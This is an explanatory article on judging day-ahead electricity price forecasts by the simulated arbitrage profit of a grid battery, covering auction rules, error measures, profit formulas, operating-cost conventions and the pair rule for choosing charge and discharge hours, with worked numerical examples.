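# Judging Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts by the Profit of a Battery

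## What does it mean to judge a price forecast by a battery's profit?

The operator of a grid battery can earn money through arbitrage, which means buying electricity in the cheap hours of the day, storing it, and selling it in the expensive ones. In the day-ahead market, the operator must choose those hours before prices are set, and so relies on a forecast. Researchers who build forecasting models compare them by giving each model's forecast to the same simulated battery, settling the trades at the actual prices, and ranking the models by the battery's profit.

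The older way to judge a price forecast is to measure how far it was from the actual prices. Profit measures how much the forecast was worth to someone who acted on it. The two measures can rank forecasts differently, and forecasters have not agreed on what to conclude when they do.

### The day-ahead auction

The day-ahead market is an auction in which buyers and sellers trade electricity for each delivery period of the next day. EPEX SPOT (2024), one of the exchanges that run it in Europe, holds the auction every day of the year and closes its order book at 12:00 on the day before delivery. Participants do not see each other's orders. According to Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market*, a common algorithm then matches orders from across Europe. For each period and each bidding zone (an area with a single price), it finds the price at which the supply and demand curves meet, within the limits of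 the network. The exchange usually announces the results from 12:45 onwards.

Everyone who trades in a given period and zone gets the same price. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) explains that buyers who bid at or above the clearing price pay the clearing price, and sellers who asked for that price or less receive it. A buyer who offered 80 EUR/MWh for an hour that clears at 60 pays 60. A battery operator who wants to be sure of trading can therefore send an unlimited bid, which is an order to buy or sell at whatever price the auction sets. The operator learns that price only afterwards.

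Researchers developed the test using hourly prices, 24 to a day, although EXAA, the Austrian exchange, has also offered quarter-hours in the noon auction since October 2025. One auction sets all 24 prices, so nobody can use the price at 3 a.m. to predict the price at 4 a.m. *From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) therefore treats the hours as 24 separate products and limits its models to information available at 11:00 on the day before delivery. That information includes the current day's prices, which were set at noon the day before, and usually the grid operators' forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. At that point, the first hour of the next day is 12 to 14 hours away and the last is 36 to 38 hours away.

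### What the battery can do

Power, in megawatts (MW), is how fast a battery charges or discharges. Capacity, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is how much energy it holds. Capacity divided by power gives the duration, the number of hours needed to fill or empty the battery. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, simulate two batteries that both hold 3 MWh. One has a power of 3 MW and fills in one hour, while the other has a power of 1 MW and takes three. The slower battery earns less because it must buy over three consecutive hours and cannot buy all its energy in the cheapest one.

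Both batteries lose some electricity, charging at 98% efficiency and discharging at 97%. To store 1 MWh, the operator has to buy 1.02 MWh, and only 0.97 MWh reaches the market on discharge. About 95% of the purchased electricity is sold, so the selling price has to be a little over 5% above the buying price to cover the losses. Each cycle, a full charge followed by a full discharge, also wears the battery, so most studies deduct an operating cost for each MWh as well.

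A battery earns money from the difference in price between hours. Prices are high when demand is high and there is little wind or sun, and they can fall below zero when demand is low and renewable output is abundant. In Germany, the growth of solar power has added a midday trough to the one at night, with peaks in the morning and evening. The general level of prices matters much less. A battery cannot earn anything on a day when the price is 200 EUR/MWh in every hour, but it can do well on a day when prices range from 10 to 90 EUR/MWh.

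### Forecasts and how to measure their errors

A point forecast gives one number for each hour, say 74 EUR/MWh at 8 p.m. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible prices for that hour, often as a list of quantiles. If the 90% quantile is 110, the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the price will be 110 or lower.

Two measures dominate the evaluation of point forecasts. Write $P_{d,h}$ for the real price on day $d$ in hour $h$ and $\hat P_{d,h}$ for the forecast, and take a test period of $D$ days with $H$ hours each. The mean absolute error is

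$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{DH}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|P_{d,h}-\hat P_{d,h}\right|,$$

the average size of a miss in EUR/MWh. The root mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{DH}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(P_{d,h}-\hat P_{d,h}\right)^2},$$

also a typical miss, but one in which large misses count for more. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 give an MAE of 3 and an RMSE of about 4.6. The two measures also reward different forecasts: the best one under squared error is the mean of the possible prices, the best under absolute error is their median, and in a market with price spikes these can lie well apart. In their 2022 review Maciejowska and colleagues advise reporting both, since researchers typically fit regressions by minimising squared errors and often train neural networks on absolute ones.

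For a probabilistic forecast the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score. If $F$ is the forecast distribution and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from it, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,P)=\mathbb{E}\left|X-P\right|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|X-X'\right|.$$

The CRPS is the average distance of the draws from the real price, minus half their average distance from each other. Lower is better. The first term grows when the distribution is in the wrong place or too wide. The second lowers the score as the draws spread out, so that a forecaster does not gain by pretending to be certain. If the distribution shrinks to a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

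In practice, researchers approximate the CRPS from quantiles. Weron and Maciejowska use 99 quantiles and average a penalty called the pinball score over them. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the penalty is $\tau$ for each euro the real price is above the quantile and $1-\tau$ for each euro it is below. Twice the average is approximately the CRPS.

These forecasts come from a few families of models. An ARX model, an autoregression with exogenous variables, computes each hour's price as a weighted sum of recent prices for the same hour and outside information such as expected demand, renewable output and fuel prices. LEAR extends this to the prices of all 24 hours on several past days and uses the LASSO, a penalty on the size of the weights, to set most of them to exactly zero. Of the 247 candidate inputs in one version, usually only a dozen or two matter. A NARX model feeds much the same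 inputs as ARX into a small neural network, so the relation between inputs and price need not be linear. A distributional deep neural network, or DDNN, outputs a whole price distribution for each hour. Pretrained foundation models are large networks, already trained on big collections of time series from many fields, that a forecaster can apply to electricity prices with little or no further training.

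### The test

The profit test has four steps.

1. Each model forecasts the next day's prices from the information available before the auction closes.
2. A fixed rule, the same for every model, turns the forecast into a schedule of hours in which to charge and hours in which to discharge.
3. The simulated trades settle at the prices that the auction really set.
4. After repeating this for every day of the test period, often several years, the researcher compares the models' profits.

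Suppose a forecast leads the operator of a 1 MWh battery to charge at 4 a.m. and discharge at 8 p.m., and the actual prices in those hours are 30 and 110 EUR/MWh. Ignoring losses and costs, the day's profit is 80 EUR. This holds even if the forecast put the two prices at 60 and 75 EUR/MWh, because the predicted prices affect the profit only through the choice of hours.

To judge whether 80 EUR is a good profit, researchers compare it with the profit of the Oracle, which is the same battery run under the same rules but with perfect knowledge of the next day's prices. If the cheapest hour was actually 1 p.m. at 20 EUR/MWh and the most expensive was 7 p.m. at 120 EUR/MWh, the Oracle makes 100 EUR. The capture rate is the profit earned with the forecast as a share of the Oracle's profit, here 80%. Weron and Maciejowska also use a lower benchmark, a battery that always charges at 4 a.m. and discharges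 at 8 p.m. This schedule needs no forecast, so a model that cannot beat its profit adds nothing for the operator.

The 2025 study by Maciejowska and colleagues illustrates why raw profit needs such a yardstick. They ran their two batteries on 192 forecasts of German prices. Averaged across the forecasts, the one-hour battery earned 3.38 EUR per MWh a day in 2020 and 94.37 in 2024. The Oracle's profit also rose, from 6.23 to 109.05, so the 28-fold increase does not mean that forecasting became 28 times better.

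The capture rate rose from 54% in 2020 to 87% in 2024, mostly because of how the study deducts operating costs. It subtracts 23.26 EUR per MWh for each daily cycle from the income of both the Oracle and the forecasts. In 2020 this removed most of what anyone could earn, so small mistakes in choosing hours lost a large part of the remainder. With the cost added back, the average forecast captured about 90% of the Oracle's income in 2020 and 89% in 2024. The capture rate is also hard to interpret when the Oracle itself earns little. With the three-hour battery in 2020, the Oracle made 1.70 EUR per MWh and the worst forecast lost 1.73.

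Capture rates from different studies are not directly comparable either, because the studies define the Oracle differently. Maciejowska and colleagues assume one full cycle every day, whereas Weron and Maciejowska let the battery sit idle on days when even the best pair of hours would lose money.

### Quality and value

The reason for judging a price forecast by a battery's profit comes from weather forecasting, where Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get from using the forecast to make decisions. A battery's profit measures value, whereas MAE, RMSE and CRPS measure quality.

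*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's view that forecasts acquire value only by influencing users' decisions. It gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the forecast is for 10 mm of rain and 5 mm falls, the error is large, but the umbrella was still the right choice. Similarly, a forecast that is 30 EUR/MWh too high in every hour has an MAE of 30 EUR/MWh, but a battery that makes one full cycle a day would follow the same schedule as with perfect foresight. Error measures also count all 24 hours of the day, even though a one-hour battery making one cycle trades in only two.

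Many firms buy their price forecasts from outside suppliers and cannot change how they are made, according to the 2025 study, so they can only choose which forecast to use. For a firm that owns a battery, the profit each forecast would earn with a similar battery is an obvious basis for that choice. Researchers often want to conclude more generally that the model with the higher profit is the better forecasting model. That conclusion goes much further, since profit also depends on the battery and the scheduling rule. The central question of *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) is whether the quality of decisions can reveal the quality of forecasts at all.

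### Where the test came from

The first studies of this kind did not use batteries. Zareipour, Canizares and Bhattacharya (2009), in *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors*, wrote that nobody had yet reported what inaccurate price forecasts cost the people who use them. They used a price forecast to plan the operation of two large electricity consumers, an industrial plant with its own generators and a municipal water works that could shift its demand between hours. They then compared each consumer's bill with its bill under perfect foresight, which is the Oracle comparison applied to costs. A 1% improvement in the forecast's mean absolute percentage error lowered costs by only about 0.1% to 0.35%, and they concluded that this error measure was a poor guide to economic impact.

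Around the same time, Delarue and co-authors did the equivalent for power stations. According to the 2022 review, forecast errors could easily push a gas plant's profit 20% below its perfect-foresight level but rarely cut a coal plant's by more than 10%, so the same errors cost some users more than others.

A later study, by Chitsaz and co-authors in 2018, scheduled a storage system in Ontario's real-time market, updating the plan every hour. Using their own forecasts, the system achieved 62% of the savings possible with perfect foresight, compared with 43% using the system operator's published forecasts. These percentages are effectively capture rates, but for a market where the storage operator can keep changing the plan.

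Uniejewski and Weron applied the exercise to the day-ahead auction in 2021, using Polish prices and a battery that bought 1 MWh and sold 0.8 MWh after losses. They used probabilistic forecasts to choose the two trading hours and set the bid prices. A year later, Maciejowska and colleagues complained that there was still no standard way to test the economic effect of a forecast and that nearly every study had its own set-up. The battery has since come closest to being that standard, presumably because it is easy to simulate with a few technical parameters and a series of public prices. Hirsch and Ziel list fifteen battery-trading studies of day-ahead price forecasts, the earliest of which is Uniejewski and Weron's.

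## How is a battery's profit per megawatt-hour calculated?

Once a forecast has fixed the hours in which the battery trades, the profit follows from the real prices in those hours, the battery's losses and its operating cost. For a battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another, the 2025 study by Maciejowska and colleagues calculates the profit in EUR per MWh as

$$\pi=\eta_{\text{dis}}\,P_{\text{sell}}-\frac{P_{\text{buy}}}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}-2C.$$

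$P_{\text{buy}}$ and $P_{\text{sell}}$ are the auction prices in the charging and discharging hours, $\eta_{\text{ch}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dis}}$ are the charging and discharging efficiencies, and $C$ is the operating cost of moving 1 MWh in one direction. The study sets $C$ at 11.63 EUR/MWh.

### One trade, term by term

The calculation starts from 1 MWh stored in the battery. The study uses a discharging efficiency of 97%, so the operator earns 0.97 times the selling price. The charging efficiency is 98%, so the operator has to buy 1/0.98 MWh to store 1 MWh, and pays the buying price divided by 0.98.

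Suppose the operator buys at 30 EUR/MWh and sells at 100. The sale brings in 97.00 EUR, the purchase costs 30.61 and the operating cost for both directions is 23.26:

$$97.00-30.61-23.26=43.13\ \text{EUR per MWh}.$$

The two prices differed by 70 EUR. Energy losses reduced that margin by only 3.61 EUR. Discharging accounted for 3.00 EUR of this, because the operator could have sold the electricity lost then at the high price. The operating cost was more than six times as large as the losses.

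The factor of two in front of $C$ is easy to miss. In slides on the same study, Maciejowska and colleagues combine the two charges into a single cost of 23.26 EUR. Deducting the paper's figure of 11.63 EUR only once would give a profit of 54.76 EUR for this trade, which is 27% too high.

A battery of 3 MWh and 3 MW makes the same trade at three times the volume and earns 129.38 EUR. Dividing by the capacity gives 43.13 EUR per MWh again, so the result does not depend on the battery's size. This holds because the simulation assumes that the battery's own orders do not move the price.

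For the study's three-hour battery, the same formula uses the average price of each block of three consecutive hours instead of a single hour's price. If prices are 30, 34 and 41 EUR/MWh in the charging block and 90, 100 and 95 EUR/MWh in the discharging block, the averages are 35 and 95 EUR/MWh, and the profit is 33.18 EUR/MWh.

### The break-even price

Setting the profit to zero and solving for the selling price gives

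$$P_{\text{sell}}=\frac{P_{\text{buy}}}{\eta_{\text{ch}}\,\eta_{\text{dis}}}+\frac{2C}{\eta_{\text{dis}}}\approx 1.052\,P_{\text{buy}}+23.98.$$

A battery that buys electricity at 30 EUR/MWh must sell it at 55.54 EUR/MWh to break even, a gap of about 25.5 EUR/MWh. Because the losses are a percentage, the gap grows slowly with the price level, reaching 34.4 EUR/MWh at a buying price of 200 EUR/MWh. At ordinary prices, nearly all of the gap comes from the operating cost.

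When the buying price is negative, the operator is paid to charge the battery. At −20 EUR/MWh, the operator receives 20.41 EUR for filling the battery with 1 MWh, and the break-even selling price falls to 2.94 EUR/MWh. If the buying price is below −22.79 EUR/MWh, the operator makes a profit even by giving the electricity away. A trade can also be profitable when both prices are negative. For example, buying at −40 and selling at −5 EUR/MWh yields a profit of 12.71 EUR. Charging losses increase income when the buying price is negative, because the operator is also paid for the electricity lost. At −20 EUR/MWh, lowering the charging efficiency to 90% would raise the income from 20.41 to 22.22 EUR.

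### The same trade under other conventions

Other studies make different assumptions about energy losses and costs for the same trade. Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2024), in *Electricity price forecasting in BESS management*, assumed 90% efficiency for both charging and discharging and set the operating cost to zero, calling it insignificant. According to the 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues, Uniejewski and Weron's 2021 study subtracted the buying price from 0.8 times the selling price, which applies the whole loss to the sale. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, used 95% efficiency for both charging and discharging and a cost of 25 EUR per cycle.

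The table applies each convention to the trade at 30 and 100 EUR/MWh. All amounts are in EUR.

| Convention | Before operating cost | Operating cost | Profit | Break-even selling price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maciejowska and colleagues, 2025 | 66.39 | 23.26 | 43.13 | 55.54 |
| Maciejowska and Uniejewski | 56.67 | 0 | 56.67 | 37.04 |
| Uniejewski and Weron, 2021 | 50.00 | 0 | 50.00 | 37.50 |
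| Lipiecki and Weron | 63.42 | 25.00 | 38.42 | 59.56 |

The highest profit is almost 50% larger than the lowest for the same hours and prices. The two most efficient batteries earn the least because they are the only ones with an operating cost.

Weron and Maciejowska multiply the selling price by $1-\eta$ and the buying price by $1+\eta$. They call $\eta$ the round-trip efficiency, but the formula only makes sense if $\eta$ is the share lost in each direction. With a loss of 5%, the example trade earns 63.50 EUR before costs, close to the 63.42 in the last row of the table. If $\eta$ were an efficiency of 95%, the operator would sell 0.05 MWh after buying 1.95 MWh, and the trade would lose 53.50 EUR before costs. Weron and Maciejowska do not state which value of $\eta$ they used.

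Profits in euros from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. A reader can add the operating cost back if the paper reports the cost and the number of trades. The efficiency assumption is harder to undo because it weights the buying and selling prices differently, and papers usually report only the combined result.

Within a single paper, the operating cost does not change the ranking of forecasts if the battery trades every day, because it lowers every forecast's profit by the same amount. The assumed efficiency, however, can change the ranking. Suppose that on the same day an operator using forecast A buys at 20 and sells at 100, while one using forecast B buys at 35 and sells at 116. With efficiencies of 98% and 97%, B earns 0.21 EUR more than A. Under the 2021 convention, A earns 2.20 EUR more than B, because lower efficiency makes a low purchase price matter more relative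 to a high selling price.

Capture rates do not solve the problem, because the operating cost distorts them, as in the German results for 2020. Weron and Maciejowska ran a battery that traded every day on an ARX forecast, once with no operating cost and once with a cost of 40 EUR per cycle. The trades were the same both times, but the cost lowered the capture rate from 90% to 80% in Germany and from 87% to 40% in Spain, where prices differed less between hours.

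### What the operating cost contains

Maciejowska and colleagues took the 11.63 EUR/MWh, along with the efficiencies, from a 2024 study by Lindberg, Zhu and Widén on day-ahead trading by renewable hybrid power parks in the Nordic countries. They call the figure "operating costs" and do not break it down. Lipiecki and Weron, who base their 25 EUR on the same estimate, say the cost covers investment, fixed and variable operation and maintenance, and battery degradation. If so, "operating costs" is a misleading name, because the figure includes part of the battery's purchase price.

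A rough check suggests that investment could account for most of the 23.26 EUR per cycle. *Multi-Region Optimal Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2026) assumes a capital cost of 100 EUR/kWh, based on a BloombergNEF survey of lithium-ion battery prices, or 100,000 EUR for a 1 MWh battery. Recovering that sum at 23.26 EUR per cycle would take about 4,300 cycles, or just under 12 years at one cycle a day.

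The assumed wear cost can determine whether arbitrage looks profitable. *Potential utilization of Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* (2021) applied a wear cost of about 100 EUR/MWh to day-ahead prices from January 2019 to September 2021 and found that arbitrage would be unprofitable in most EU countries. In Spain, it would have been profitable only at a wear cost below 20 EUR/MWh. Prices have changed considerably since then. If the 2025 study had deducted 100 EUR per cycle instead of 23.26, its one-hour battery with perfect foresight would have lost an average of 70.51 EUR per MWh a day in Germany in 2020, but earned 32.31 in 2024.

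### Should past investment decide whether to trade?

The investment in the battery arguably should not count toward this cost, because the owner has already made it and recovers none of it by leaving the battery idle tomorrow. Tomorrow's trading decision should depend only on the costs that trading would add, such as wear.

Suppose 15 of the 23.26 EUR cover investment and fixed maintenance, and the remaining 8.26 cover wear and other operating costs (the split is made up for illustration). On a day when a trade would bring in 12 EUR after losses, an operator who deducts the full cost stays idle, even though trading would leave the owner 3.74 EUR better off.

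The full cost is an average, similar to the levelised cost of a power station. *Levelized Cost of Energy Calculation for Energy Storage Systems* (2016) defines levelised cost as the net present value of all costs over the station's lifetime divided by the energy it generates, and adapts this measure to storage. This average helps an investor decide whether to build a battery, but the daily decision about whether to use it depends on the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more cycle.

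The objection is not fully right, though, because wear and investment overlap. If a battery costs 100,000 EUR and fails after 5,000 cycles, however long they take, each cycle uses up 20 EUR of the purchase price, and an operator who skips a poor day saves a cycle for a better one. If a battery at the same price instead fails after ten years, however little it is used, its average cost at one cycle a day is higher, at 27.40 EUR per cycle. But skipping a day saves none of that cost, so its owner should trade whenever the income covers losses and other running costs.

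Real batteries age with both use and time, so the right deduction probably lies between these cases. Even for the battery that wears out purely through use, the purchase price is only a proxy for what the saved cycle could earn later, or what the owner gains by replacing the battery later. Falling battery prices reduce the gain from delaying replacement, and the BloombergNEF survey found that the average price of a lithium-ion pack fell by 8% in a year.

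Battery wear can cost enough to affect profit. *Optimal Operation of Hybrid Power Plants* (Lindberg, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that increasing the battery's energy capacity at a hybrid park in Sweden raised degradation costs by more than the additional income justified. A simulation with no operating cost would leave out this cost and cycle the battery for very small gains.

The objection matters more for a forecast comparison if the simulated battery can stay idle. In the 2025 study it cannot, so the cost doesn't affect its trades. Lipiecki and Weron let the battery trade only if the forecast profit is positive after deducting the 25 EUR. With unlimited bids, it traded on about 93% of days in Germany, 86% in Spain and 82% in Poland. If part of the 25 EUR is sunk, some of the skipped days would have been worth trading, and the test leaves out the profit a forecast could have earned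 by picking the right hours on those days.

The 40 EUR that Weron and Maciejowska deduct is easier to defend as part of the daily decision, because they base it on German grid fees, which an operator would owe only on electricity it bought. Deducting this cost reduced the share of days on which the Oracle traded from more than 99% in both countries to 80% in Germany and 57% in Spain.

### Profit per MWh, per trade and in total

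"Profit per MWh" can mean profit per MWh bought, per MWh sold, or per MWh of battery capacity. Maciejowska and colleagues describe their figure as profit per MWh of traded electricity but divide by the battery's capacity, which differs from both the amount bought and the amount sold. In Uniejewski and Weron's 2021 study, the company buys 1 MWh for a battery with a nominal capacity of 1.25 MWh, because the charge must never fall below 20%. The 50 EUR in the table is therefore the profit per MWh bought, and the profit per MWh of nominal capacity would be 40 EUR. In their 2022 version of the strategy, which the review by Maciejowska and colleagues also describes, the battery has to be twice as large to trade the same volume, so the same trade would yield 20 EUR per MWh of capacity.

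Dividing profit by power instead of capacity can reverse the ranking of two batteries. With perfect foresight in 2024, the one-hour battery in the 2025 study earned 109.05 EUR per MWh of capacity a day, and the three-hour battery earned 86.33. Per MW of power, the one-hour battery still earned 109.05, but the three-hour battery earned 258.99 because it has three times as much storage per megawatt.

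Lipiecki and Weron report total profit over five years for a 1 MWh battery. Using DDNN forecasts and bids without price limits, the battery made 130,434 EUR in Germany. That is 71.43 EUR per day over all 1,826 days, or about 77 EUR per trade, because the battery was idle on some days. When one version of the strategy also used the forecasts to set price limits on its orders, it traded on only 1,346 days. Profit per trade rose to about 85 EUR, but total profit fell to 114,197 EUR. Total profit, or profit per day with idle days counted as zero, is therefore a safer basis for ranking forecasts than profit per trade, which can rise when an operator trades only on the most promising days and earns less overall.

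None of these figures is a return on the investment. The one-hour battery's average profit of 94.37 EUR per MWh a day in 2024 comes to about 34,500 EUR over the year, after subtracting the operating cost. If that cost already includes the investment, comparing the profit with a purchase price of 100,000 EUR would count the investment twice. Before the operating cost, the battery earned about 43,000 EUR, from which the owner would still have to pay for maintenance.

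## How does an operator choose when to charge and discharge?

Before the auction, the operator puts forecast prices into the formula for the battery's profit, calculates what each possible schedule would earn, and chooses the most profitable one. A battery that makes one cycle a day has so few possible schedules that a computer can try them all.

### The pair rule

The basic rule has five steps.

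1. List every combination of a charging block and a discharging block, each as long as the battery's duration.
2. Keep the pairs in which the charging block ends before the discharging block begins.
3. Calculate each pair's predicted profit with the profit formula, using the average forecast price in each block.
4. Choose the pair with the highest predicted profit.
5. Send unlimited bids to buy in the charging block and sell in the discharging block.

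A one-hour battery charges in one hour of the day and discharges in a later one, so a 24-hour day offers 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 possible pairs. If the day has $n$ periods and charging and discharging each take $B$ consecutive periods, the number of pairs is $(n-2B+1)(n-2B+2)/2$, so a three-hour battery has only 190. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Europe continues move to 15-minute power market settlement, increasing value of flexibility* (2025), the EU's day-ahead market switched to quarter-hour periods on 30 September 2025. A one-hour battery now needs four consecutive periods out of 96 to charge and four more to discharge, which gives 4,005 pairs, still a trivial number to check for a single forecast.

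The second step is needed because the battery starts the day empty. On a sunny day, the price may peak at 8 a.m. and reach its lowest point at 1 p.m. An operator who picked the cheapest and most expensive hours would be promising to sell electricity at 8 a.m., before the battery had charged. Under the pair rule, the operator would probably charge at 1 p.m. and discharge in the evening instead.

Choosing the hours is harder on days with two cheap periods. *Loss functions in regression models* (Serafin and Weron, 2024) gives an example from Germany on 9 December 2023, when the best pair was to charge in hour 15 and discharge in hour 20. Forecasts of the 24 hourly prices led to hours 5 and 20, which had the right evening peak but the night trough instead of the afternoon one. A model that directly forecast the price difference between each pair of hours led to hours 14 and 20.

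Unlimited bids ensure that both trades go through and the battery is empty again at the end of the day. However, the operator risks trading at a bad price, which for a seller can be far below zero. According to the NEMO Committee's *Harmonised minimum clearing price for SDAC* (2026), the lowest price the European auction allows fell from −500 to −600 EUR/MWh on 28 May 2026. Limit orders protect against bad prices, but the auction may then accept only one of the two orders.

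Exchanges also offer loop blocks, an order type designed for storage. EPEX SPOT (2018) describes a loop block as a buy block and a sell block that the auction executes or rejects together. Hirsch and Ziel note that acceptance depends on the combined cash flow of the two blocks. A loop block would therefore let the operator make the trade conditional on the actual price difference. The basic profit test does not use this option.

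### An eight-hour day

A shortened day of eight hours is small enough to work through by hand. Prices are in EUR/MWh.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecast | 30 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Real price | 25 | 15 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 45 | 100 | 90 |

The battery charges at 98% efficiency, discharges at 97% and costs 23.26 EUR per MWh for each cycle. A one-hour battery has 28 admissible pairs. The best on the forecast is to charge in hour 2 and discharge in hour 7, with a predicted profit of 82.94 EUR per MWh. At the real prices this schedule earns

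$$0.97\times100-\frac{15}{0.98}-23.26=58.43\ \text{EUR per MWh}.$$

The Oracle also sells in hour 7 but buys in hour 4, when the real price was 5 EUR/MWh. It earns 68.64 EUR per MWh, so the capture rate is 85%.

A three-hour battery has only six admissible pairs of blocks. The table gives the profit of each in EUR per MWh of capacity.

| Charge | Discharge | Predicted profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
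| Hours 1–3 | Hours 4–6 | −19.92 | −24.69 |
| Hours 1–3 | Hours 5–7 | 7.56 | 6.03 |
| Hours 1–3 | Hours 6–8 | 17.26 | 23.81 |
| Hours 2–4 | Hours 5–7 | 5.86 | 12.83 |
| Hours 2–4 | Hours 6–8 | 15.56 | 30.61 |
| Hours 3–5 | Hours 6–8 | 8.76 | 23.81 |

The operator charges in hours 1–3, discharges in hours 6–8 and earns 23.81 EUR. The Oracle charges one hour later and earns 30.61 EUR, so the capture rate is 78%.

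### Why a slower battery earns less

With the three-hour battery, the operator bought only a third of the electricity in hour 2 at 15 EUR/MWh and the rest at 25 and 45, so the average purchase price was 28.33. Selling partly in hour 6 at 45 EUR/MWh lowered the average selling price to 78.33, compared with 100 for the one-hour battery. The Oracle's profit is also less than half as large with the slower battery, so perfect foresight does not remove this disadvantage.

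The slower battery's schedule also depends on more of the forecast. For the one-hour battery, the forecasts for the other six hours could have been anything between 10 and 120 EUR/MWh without changing the choice of hours 2 and 7. It would have bought in hour 4 only if the forecast for that hour had been below 10 instead of 35. For the three-hour battery, the choice between charging in hours 1–3 and 2–4 depends on whether hour 1 or hour 4 has the lower forecast price. Lowering the forecast for hour 4 from 35 to 29 would have given the battery the Oracle's schedule.

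In the German data, Maciejowska and colleagues found that the slower battery's profit depended more on how well a forecast followed the shape of the daily price curve. Even so, the slower battery captured a larger share of the possible profit, unlike in the eight-hour example. From 2021 to 2024, their average forecast captured 90% to 93% of the Oracle's profit each year with the three-hour battery, compared with 86% to 90% with the one-hour battery. This is probably because a timing error matters less in a longer block. An operator who starts a three-hour block one hour too early still trades in two of the three best hours, whereas the same error makes a one-hour battery miss its best hour.

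### Trading every day or only when it looks profitable

The pair rule always selects a best pair, even if every pair is likely to lose money. Suppose the lowest forecast price of the day is 40 EUR/MWh and the highest, later that day, is 60 EUR/MWh. With the same battery, the predicted profit is −5.88 EUR per MWh. If the study requires one cycle every day, as Maciejowska and colleagues do, the operator trades anyway. If the actual prices are 42 and 61 EUR/MWh, the operator loses 6.95 EUR.

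Alternatively, the operator can trade only if the predicted profit exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Under this rule, the operator stays idle on this day and makes zero profit. That would have been the wrong choice if the evening price had turned out to be 80 EUR/MWh, because the compulsory trade would have earned 11.48 EUR.

Serafin and Weron added such a threshold to the strategy that Uniejewski and Weron introduced in 2021, comparing it with the predicted price difference after losses but before operating costs. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, set both the threshold and the operating cost at 50 EUR, so their battery trades only when the forecast implies that it will at least break even. How often it trades depends heavily on the market. Dividing their total profits by the profits per trade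 gives about 304 trading days for the Oracle in Germany in 2022, but only 25 in New England in 2021. With the simplest forecasting model, the battery traded on only seven days in New England that year and earned 130 dollars, compared with 640 for the Oracle.

A stricter version accounts for forecast uncertainty. In *Estimating Dynamic Conditional Spread Densities to Optimise Daily Storage Trading of Electricity* (2019), the battery trades only if the operator can be 95% confident that the profit per MWh will exceed the round-trip cost.

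Weron and Maciejowska measured the value of the option to stay idle by running the same point forecast with and without it. With no operating cost, the option made almost no difference. With a cost of 40 EUR per cycle, refusing trades with a negative predicted profit raised the capture rate from 80% to 83% in Germany and from 40% to 61% in Spain. The Spanish operator skipped about 277 of the 1,096 days, and dividing the improvement by the days skipped shows that the average skipped trade would have lost roughly 19 EUR.

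Even so, the Spanish operator traded on 75% of days, while the Oracle traded on only 57%. This is probably partly because the operator picks the highest of 276 predicted profits, which is often an overestimate. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) cites a result by Matsumoto and Sasanuma that forecast noise makes batteries trade too much and that a safety margin reduces the problem. This supports setting the threshold somewhat above zero.

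An operator with a threshold also needs the forecast to get the size of the price differences right, which matters much less if the battery must trade every day. Suppose a forecaster flattens the eight-hour forecast so that each price is a fifth as far from the day's average as before. Hours 2 and 7 are still forecast to be the cheapest and the most expensive, at 39.50 and 61.50 EUR/MWh, so a battery that must trade still earns 58.43 EUR. But the predicted profit is now −3.91 EUR, so an operator with a threshold of zero stays idle and earns nothing.

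Mukherjee and Panda give an example in which correcting a forecast makes it more accurate but causes the operator to miss a profitable trade. The battery has no losses, the total trading cost is 4, the real prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast prices are 7 and 14. The predicted difference of 7 exceeds the cost, so the operator trades and earns 1. If the market has a price cap of 10 and the operator lowers the forecast of 14 to the cap, the mean squared error falls from 10 to 2. But the predicted difference shrinks to 3, which is less than the cost, so the operator does not trade.

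A forecast that is 30 EUR/MWh too high in every hour does much less harm, because it lowers the predicted profit of a full cycle by only 1.51 EUR. This can change the decision only on days when the predicted profit is close to the threshold.

### Several cycles and partial charging

The pair rule cannot handle a battery that may charge twice a day or fill only partly. For this, researchers write the schedule as an optimisation problem. Let $u_t$ be the energy that goes into storage in period $t$, $v_t$ the energy that comes out, and $x_t$ the energy stored at the end of the period. For a battery with capacity $E$ and power $R$, and $n$ periods of $\Delta$ hours, the operator maximises the predicted profit

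$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\eta_{\text{dis}}\hat P_t v_t-\frac{\hat P_t u_t}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}-C\,(u_t+v_t)\right]$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
x_t&=x_{t-1}+u_t-v_t && \text{(energy balance)}\\
0&\le u_t\le R\Delta,\quad 0\le v_t\le R\Delta && \text{(power limits)}\\
0&\le x_t\le E && \text{(storage limit)}\\
x_n&=x_0 && \text{(end of day)}\\
u_t v_t&=0 && \text{(no charging and discharging at once)}
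\end{aligned}$$

The objective is to maximize total profit, using the earlier profit formula summed over all periods. Doing nothing satisfies every constraint, so the operator can stay idle unless some schedule gives a profit above zero.

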